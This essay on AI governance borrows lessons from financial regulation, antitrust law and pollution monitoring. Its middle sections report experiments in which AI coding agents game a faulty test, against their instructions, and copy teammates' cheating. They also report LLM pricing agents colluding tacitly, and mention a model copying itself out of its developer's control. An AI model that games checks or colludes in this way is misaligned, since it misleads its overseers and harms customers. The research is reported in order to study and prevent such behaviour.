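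Resolution plans have not ended rescues, but they have changed who benefits from them. In 2008 many governments kept failing banks alive. In 2023 the failing American banks closed and their owners lost their investments, while the rescue protected depositors. The plans may also have made some smaller failures cheaper, but that is hard to measure. Their main weakness is that a government promises in calm times to let banks fail, then has to keep that promise in a panic, when breaking it looks safer.

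### When many agents share one model

Financial authorities have begun to apply these ideas to AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that banks could come to depend on a few AI suppliers and that similar models could lead them to trade alike. The Bank of England raised similar concerns in April 2025. So far, this work consists mostly of monitoring and general principles. Aldridge and Krawciw criticize recent reports by the international body for securities regulators for the same limitation.

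The fullest theoretical treatment is by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that adding more AI agents cannot protect against a fault in a model they all share. A simplified version shows why. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of failing for reasons of its own, and there is a 1% chance of a fault in the shared model that makes every agent fail. The chance that all n agents fail is then

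0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ.

| Number of agents checking the same task | All fail, with no shared fault | All fail, with a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1.00% |

The second agent helps a great deal, the third helps slightly, and after that extra agents achieve almost nothing.

Nagaraj and Lee also explain why AI has no real equivalent of bank capital. Capital works because a bank's losses and its buffer are both in money, so a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss occurs. An AI agent might leak private records, make a wrong payment and break a law in the same session, and no reserve can make leaked records private again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that irreversible harm has to be prevented, either by making agents unable to take the dangerous action or by limiting how many agents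 depend on one model. The same reasoning applies to halts, because pausing agents cannot undo an irreversible act in the way that exchanges could cancel many of the worst trades of May 2010.

Part of this conclusion follows directly from the assumption that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens. In practice, a bank can require a person to approve large payments, which would stop some of them. The monograph also uses illustrative numbers, so it shows how shared failures could work but does not estimate how likely they are.

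Buying models from several developers may provide less protection than it seems. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. A supervisor can mistake this kind of agreement for confirmation that an answer is right. Gradient Institute therefore recommends adding checks of a different kind, such as human reviewers or fixed rules.

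Different models can also fail together if they influence one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents which defer more to their peers under stress can move together even when they share no model. Diversity also adds work, since a company that uses five models has five sets of faults to find and five suppliers to protect from attack.

The EU's AI Act classifies models as posing systemic risk mainly by the compute used to train them, and gives little weight to how widely they are used. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticize this approach in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. A modest model built into hospitals, courts and banks could cause a wider failure than a larger one with few users. Greenwood and colleagues' formula supports this objection, because it treats a bank's size as only one of four factors that make the bank dangerous to others.

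### Planning a joint response

Developers have so far put more effort into preventing accidents than into planning what they would do together after one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, attributes this to free-riding, because each company would rather leave the cost of emergency staff or a shutdown to others. As a result, developers, cloud companies and governments might discuss their responses for the first time during a crisis.

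Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but does not improve itself further. Developers, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

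The registry would resemble a collection of living wills, except that the plans would have to fit together. If a developer planned to switch off a model and a hospital's plan relied on that model, the conflict would be discovered before an emergency. The bond would also address a weakness that the 2023 bank failures exposed, because it would make breaking a promise expensive. But it would bind companies more easily than governments, and governments were the ones that set aside the plans in 2023. A government might likewise hesitate to let an AI company fail if much of the economy depended on it. Regular drills would probably reveal more than written plans alone, because participants would have to carry out the plans.

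### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also spread misconduct by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI coding agents. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

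In the first experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work and see whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw the system accept a teammate's cheating, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. When the instructions told agents working alone that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and whose instructions didn't say this.

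In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. An "accepted" label probably suggested to agents that cheating was allowed, and the code probably showed them how to do it. A rejected cheat lacks that label but still shows the method, which suggests that teams should keep rejected cheats out of the shared record.

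Early warnings helped more. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When an honest agent sent a message naming the fault and the rule, the number fell to 12, and after a second message it fell to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheater led 30% of agents to cheat within three more rounds, compared with 12% when there were warnings.

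The habit did not always last. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem. Susceptibility also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's models, so the ranking may depend on the task.

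Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The results therefore show how easily cheating can spread under these conditions, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

### Naming someone responsible

Teams of agents can also do harm because each member leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of Claude agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. A manager agent divided the work among eight programmers.

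The teams' programs missed more cases than those built by a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the difference between teams and single agents.

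| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 percentage points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 |
| Team with a named safety lead | +26 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +32 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. A lead alone worked well with three models but unevenly with two, so combining a lead with a specification was the most dependable approach.

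The results were less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview showed almost no gap on this task, and even the combined remedy only partly closed the gap for one of the other models. All the agents were Claude models, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so other teams of agents may behave differently.

Britain adopted a similar remedy for human organisations after the financial crisis. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of the areas they answer for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of TSB Bank £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. He had not made sure that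 the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. An executive who buys an AI system from another company could likewise be asked whether they made sure the supplier was properly checked.

In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's banking regulator, most of the firms surveyed said the rules had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, since firms benefit from telling their regulator so, and penalties against individual managers have been rare. The agent experiments offer cleaner evidence that assigning responsibility clearly can matter even without a penalty. The safety lead had nothing to lose personally, but it had a reason to check the whole system and the authority to repair it, and a manager who has the title without that authority may only be someone to blame.

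Making a named person responsible for risk works within an organisation but does little about harm that arises from how organisations interact. In the forced-sale example, each of the ten banks could have a conscientious risk manager, and each manager would still be right to sell. Likewise, an AI company could make one executive answerable for testing its models, but that executive would have no authority over a rival's release date.

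## Competition law as remedy and as obstacle

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output, because such agreements usually raise prices for customers. It does much less about firms that keep prices high without an agreement. It may also prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even for safety reasons.

### How high prices last without an agreement

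Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns $1,000 a day. A station that undercuts its rival earns $1,800 that day. The rival responds the next morning, and each earns $400 a day in the price war that follows.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the owner values future profit. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow, so a patient owner has a δ close to 1. If both stations keep the high price indefinitely, each expects

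1,000 + 1,000δ + 1,000δ² + … = 1,000 ÷ (1 − δ).

If one undercuts and the price war never ends, it expects

1,800 + 400δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Keeping the high price is at least as good when δ is 800 ÷ 1,400 or more, which is about 0.57. In general, if a firm earns C at the high price, D on the day it undercuts and W in a price war, high prices can last when

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − W).

The threat of a two-day price war is enough to deter a patient owner from undercutting, because undercutting gains $800 once and each day of the war costs $600. If the other station's owner took a week to notice the cut, undercutting would gain $5,600, and the war would have to last ten days. Quick responses therefore make high prices easier to sustain, and software can respond within minutes.

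High prices are also harder to sustain when there are more firms. Suppose n firms sell identical products and share the monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and afterwards no firm makes a profit. High prices can then last only if δ, the weight a firm gives next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/n.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ at which high prices can last |
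|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Meeting this condition makes high prices possible but does not guarantee them. If each firm expects the others to charge the low price, none gains by raising its own. To reach a high price, the firms have to settle on it without discussing it.

### Why the law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The two station owners have done none of these things, since each looked across the road and made the best decision for their own business. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful", and in 2007 it ruled that plaintiffs need more than evidence that firms behaved alike.

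The legal scholar Donald Turner explained in 1962 why a court would struggle to order the stations to stop. It would have to either tell each owner to ignore how the other will respond, which no sensible owner can do, or set the price itself and become a price regulator.

Authorities have a much better tool against real conspiracies. Leniency programmes let the first cartel member to confess escape prosecution, which puts the members in a prisoner's dilemma, since each fears that another will confess first. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that after the United States strengthened its programme in 1993, cartel discoveries rose and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the programme first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Leniency doesn't help against tacit collusion, because the firms have nothing to confess and nobody to inform on.

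### Pricing software

Emilio Calvano and co-authors (2020) showed that simple learning programs can arrive at tacit collusion by themselves. Two programs competed in a simulated market with 15 possible prices. Both used Q-learning, in which a program records how profitable each price has been in each situation, usually picks the most profitable one and occasionally tries another. They were given the previous round's prices but no instructions to cooperate.

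The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made compared with competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices returned to roughly their old level within about seven rounds. In the main version of the experiment, the share of the extra profit fell from 85% with two programs to 64% with three and 56% with four.

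The pricing programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to reach stable behavior. If firms set one price a day, that would take more than 2,300 years. Firms could train them in a simulation first, but critics have also pointed out that a competitor could easily exploit the programs.

Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where stations have to report every price change to a public database and pricing software became widely available in about 2017. The researchers could not see who had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to a 2020 draft of the study. Stations without local competitors did not raise their margins, so better knowledge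 of customers probably does not explain the increase.

The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software. That delay is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour and could not examine the programs. The stations' owners might also have changed strategy when they bought the software.

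Large language models remove one obstacle to tacit collusion by software, because they don't need long training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two models set prices in a market like Calvano's. The researchers told each model to maximise long-term profit, but did not suggest that it retaliate or avoid price wars. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

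Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. One set of instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to monopoly levels. A regulator reading either set would have found nothing about collusion. Fish and colleagues also stopped some runs and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set a substantially higher price, so reasoning about price wars was probably one cause of the high prices.

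High prices may be less stable when the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly with agents built on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that values only short-term profit | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
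| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Customers did not benefit when the models differed in size, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Adding a third seller slowed collusion but did not prevent it. Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when firms used different kinds of pricing agents, so it is unclear how much such variety protects customers. Both sets of experiments also leave out much of a real market, such as new competitors and managers who overrule the software.

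### Remedies that need no culprit

If a few firms can collude without an agreement, authorities can try to change the conditions that make it possible, for example by blocking mergers. In 2008 the American brewers Miller and Coors combined their US businesses with the government's approval. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg (2017) found that prices soon rose at the new company and at its main rival, Anheuser-Busch, and estimated that they were 6–8% higher than if the brewers had continued to compete normally. In 2013 the Justice Department sued to stop Anheuser-Busch's parent company from buying the Mexican brewer Modelo, partly because Modelo often refused to follow its rivals' price increases. The companies settled by selling Modelo's American business to another firm. Merger control does not require proof that anyone has misbehaved, but it comes too late for an industry that already has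 only a few firms.

Authorities can also restrict the information firms share. In 2024 the Justice Department accused RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, of using private data from competing landlords. That year the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and may train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. It must also accept a monitor and change features that discouraged rent cuts. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Keppo and colleagues see their data experiment as support for this kind of remedy, because unequal access to data cut the price increase by about two thirds.

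New York and California passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. Under New York's law, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly relies on software that coordinates several owners' rents counts as party to an unlawful agreement. California made it easier to sue over a pricing program that competitors share. Neither law covers the harder case of two firms that each run their own software and watch each other's public prices.

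A stronger remedy is to give competitors access to the source of a dominant firm's strength. In 1956 the US government settled a case against Bell, the telephone monopoly, by requiring it to license its existing patents, about 7,800 of them, without royalties. Martin Watzinger and co-authors (2020) compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents owned by others. In an early version of the study, they estimated that the licensing increased citations of Bell's patents by 17% over five years, mostly from young and small companies. But innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, where Bell remained in control and bought from its own subsidiary. They conclude that forced licensing works only if the dominant firm cannot keep competitors out of the market. The government broke up the telephone monopoly in 1984.

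These remedies could make an AI race worse. Developers who slow down because they expect their rivals to do the same must meet the condition on δ above, which gets harder as the number of developers grows. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a disaster was also more likely with five teams than with two. Splitting up a leading developer, or forcing it to license its models, would probably lower prices and give more companies the means to race. Forcing it to license only its safety methods would avoid part of this problem.

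### The 2026 lawsuit over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

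Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that Amodei's essay and the other leaders' public replies amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), they trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior staff from several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

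To win under Section 1, the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed to something. Four executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily made a commitment to one another. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why a formal pause would be much easier to attack. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for it. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

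Safety may not be an accepted justification even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, since most of the victims would be outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

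The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, higher if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and highest if the companies make a direct agreement with one another. Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but also help to prove that an agreement exists.

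Developers could instead slow down tacitly, each responding to what it sees its rivals do without agreeing to anything. But they train models in private, so their rivals' behaviour is harder to see than the prices petrol stations post on large signs. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. If other developers did the same and the evaluators published their findings, each developer could see whether the others were holding back. Publication might still attract suspicion if the findings revealed future plans. a16z (2026), an investor in technology companies, supports legal protection for joint AI testing and for sharing information about misuse, but wants the exchange of innovation plans to remain "highly suspect".

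### Existing routes for cooperation

Some forms of safety cooperation don't need a waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room to work together than the debate suggests. The table below lists the main American routes to cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes several of them in more detail.

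| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Registered joint research | Rule of reason and no triple damages | Excludes agreements to restrict output |
| Standards body | Similar protection for the body when it writes standards | Members may use standards to exclude rivals |
| Agency guidelines | A statement of how federal agencies will enforce the law | Do not bind states or private plaintiffs |
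| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of one proposal | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
| Government-sponsored agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | Needs a national defence purpose and official supervision |
| Law that requires a pause | Companies comply with a legal duty and do not need to agree | Congress has to pass it |

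The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. New guidelines would help companies that fear enforcement by the agencies, but they would not have stopped the September lawsuit, because private customers brought it. Congress would probably have to pass any waiver that covered such suits. Earlier in 2026, some senators tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026).

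The Defense Production Act shows how government-ordered coordination could work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let competing companies plan the supply of medical equipment together. Their agreement aimed to increase supply, whereas a joint slowdown by AI companies would reduce it.

Fear of an antitrust lawsuit can stop cooperation before any court has ruled. Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance had promised to reduce emissions linked to their business. In 2023 a group of 23 state attorneys general questioned whether the alliance broke antitrust law. Many of the largest members left, and the alliance closed the next year, though political hostility to climate policy probably contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those that were already public. Felstead suggests that antitrust worries may have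 been the reason, though each company would also have wanted to protect its unreleased products.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needs special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would be useful. One expert thought a standards body could handle safety within existing law. Another wanted regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to be safe. At least one was open to an exemption, calling explicit coordination without one a slippery slope. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published no count of the answers, so the survey is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

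### Competition as the danger or the safeguard

Supporters of letting developers coordinate argue that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and that antitrust law keeps them from agreeing to hold back. Banning agreements between competitors makes sense when they compete on price, because their customers benefit. But if competition leads developers to skip safety work, the public bears part of the resulting harm, and the ban helps that harm continue.

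Opponents reply that the companies would also profit from a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want barriers against new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

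Past cases give these critics some support. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to vote against approving a rival plastic product at a fire-safety association's meeting, and the proposal failed by four votes. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum; Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The carmakers could legally have discussed many technical questions, but they also used their meetings to hold back a technology that protects the public. AI developers with permission to discuss safety could likewise agree on weak safeguards.

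An exemption could reduce this danger if it covered only limits on training more capable models and left companies to compete on the price of existing products and the quality of their safeguards. A government agency could also approve each limit, publish it and set an end date. But outsiders would still find it hard to tell whether the companies had chosen a limit for safety or to preserve their lead.

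A law that sets the limits would take that choice away from the companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require testing, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Developers could obey it without agreeing with one another, which would largely remove the antitrust problem. Ferguson's concern would remain, because large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than new ones. Congress could apply the rules only to models above a certain level of compute or capability, so a new company would face them only once it had nearly caught up.

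## Detecting who breaks the rules

Any limit on AI, whether companies agree on it or a legislature imposes it, needs someone to notice when a developer exceeds it. The ozone treaty had such a check because wind carries CFCs around the world, so scientists in one country can measure, without asking permission, what factories in another release. In the 2010s they detected a large violation this way, and it soon shrank. Fisheries managers and bank regulators get more of their information from the people they regulate, and their measurements have been less reliable.

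### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and the treaty required all of it to end by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink as less gas remains in the foam. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast after 2012 as in the decade before.

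Scientists can roughly estimate emissions of CFC-11 from its level in air samples. The gas lasts about 57.5 years on average before sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys it. Between 2002 and 2012 the air held about 247 parts per trillion, so about 4.3 parts should have disappeared each year. The level fell by only 2.1 parts a year, so new emissions must have replaced the other 2.2. By 2016 the level was about 231, so 4.0 parts a year should have disappeared, but it was falling by only 1.0. Emissions had therefore risen to 3.0 parts a year. At roughly 23,000 tonnes per part, emissions rose from about 51,000 tonnes a year to 69,000. With more detailed models, Montzka and colleagues estimated a rise from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%.

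The researchers also considered innocent explanations. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But in simulations with constant emissions, the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres did not grow, whereas the measured difference grew by 50%. Demolition of old buildings would have released CFC-11 first in rich countries, but American emissions were falling. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had also begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Most likely, someone was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

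Investigators from a campaign group went to China soon afterwards and found foam makers widely using illegal CFC-11, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then traced much of the gas to eastern China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes in CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over them, and wind models showed where that air had been. Emissions from eastern China, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. That was 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

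Between 2018 and 2019, global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly their level before the violation. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with 7,200 before 2013. The timing suggests that exposure helped to end the violation. But Chinese authorities had already closed some illegal plants in the preceding years, according to The Conversation (2019), so exposure was probably not the only cause. The other members did not have to use the treaty's trade penalties.

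However, the first published report of the increase came five years after it began. By 2020 the secret production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam and equipment, from which it will leak for decades.

Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase. The stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded nothing suspicious, but large parts of the world have no station close enough to identify a regional source, so a factory there could raise the global total without anyone knowing where it was. Governments may also be tempted to close stations, because nothing seems to go wrong until someone cheats. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer's recovery is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*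 (2026). Tracking ozone and tracing CFCs are different tasks, but both depend on measurements that continue for decades.

### Fish counts and bank stress tests

Scientists can't count the fish in a sea directly, so they estimate a stock from survey catches, the age of the fish and boats' reports. Those reports can mislead them even when every skipper is honest. As a stock shrinks, the remaining fish may gather in a few places that skippers know well, so the catch per day stays high. This contributed to the overestimate of Newfoundland's cod. Commercial trawlers were still catching plenty of cod while research vessels, which sampled the whole area, were finding fewer.

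In *Stock Assessment Models Overstate Sustainability of the World's Fisheries* (2024), Graham Edgar and co-authors compared earlier estimates for 230 fisheries with the latest estimates for the same years. The earlier estimates were generally too high for overfished stocks, and some reported recoveries had not happened. Edgar's group calculated that the number of collapsed stocks was probably 85% higher than in official assessments.

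That figure can be disputed, because the latest estimate also comes from a model and may need correcting. Choosing stocks that now look depleted also tends to select those whose earlier estimates were too high. Both objections concern the size of the error, but they also show how weak the measurement is, since scientists can argue for years about whether a stock had recovered.

Bank regulators face a different problem, because a bank may gain by making its own figures look better. Regulators use stress tests to estimate whether each bank would have enough capital left after a severe recession. In the European version, the banks run the calculation themselves and supervisors check it. The Federal Reserve uses its own models, but the banks supply the data on their loans.

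Matthew Plosser and João Santos (2018) tested the risk estimates that banks report by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Several banks often lend to a company together, so their estimates of its chance of default should be similar. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, which reduced the capital they had to hold. Regulators can make this comparison only where banks share a borrower.

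A stress test can also miss a weak bank when the data are accurate. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. A month before Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators published a test scenario in which interest rates fell. The bank's losses came from rising rates, and the test did not cover it in any case.

### What outsiders can count in AI

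Some parts of AI development are hard to hide. Data centres for training leading models are large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and their own power connections. In April 2025 an environmental law group published aerial thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis that showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for permits for only 15.

Larger training runs are easier to detect. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

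| Operations in the training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | About 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²² | 3 | 4 kilowatts |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs as much power as a small town. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow, could be done in an ordinary office building. A strict compute cap is therefore much harder to police from outside than a loose one. To address this, the draft would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

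In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build the capacity to halt AI development before deciding whether to halt it. They think rivals' projects are fairly visible now because leading models need many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change because newer chips are more powerful and better training methods need fewer of them.

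Other parts of AI development leave almost no trace. An algorithm may be a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's head. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. When a company uses an unreleased model for its own research, the data centre looks the same from outside as when it serves customers.

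Protecting these secrets can also make a rival's progress harder to see. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. Security would have to be strong enough to keep the models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening. Probably no one could maintain this balance for long.

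### Tracking the chips

Chips are the most promising thing to count because so few companies can make advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the specialised memory these chips use. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new chips before anyone bought them. But China is building its own supply chain, so an inventory would need its cooperation too.

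Counting chips at the factory does not show where they go. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. A single buyer with all 140,000 could do almost five of the largest runs in the table at the same time. The wide range also shows how little governments knew about chips they were trying to control.

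One proposal is to have each chip report its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot speed it up. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exporters to include some form of location check. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. It also shows only where a chip is, so a chip in an approved data centre can still be used in a forbidden training run.

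### Checking what the chips did

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how owners use their chips. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the records and ask the owner which training run the weights came from. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of that run to see whether it produced the same weights.

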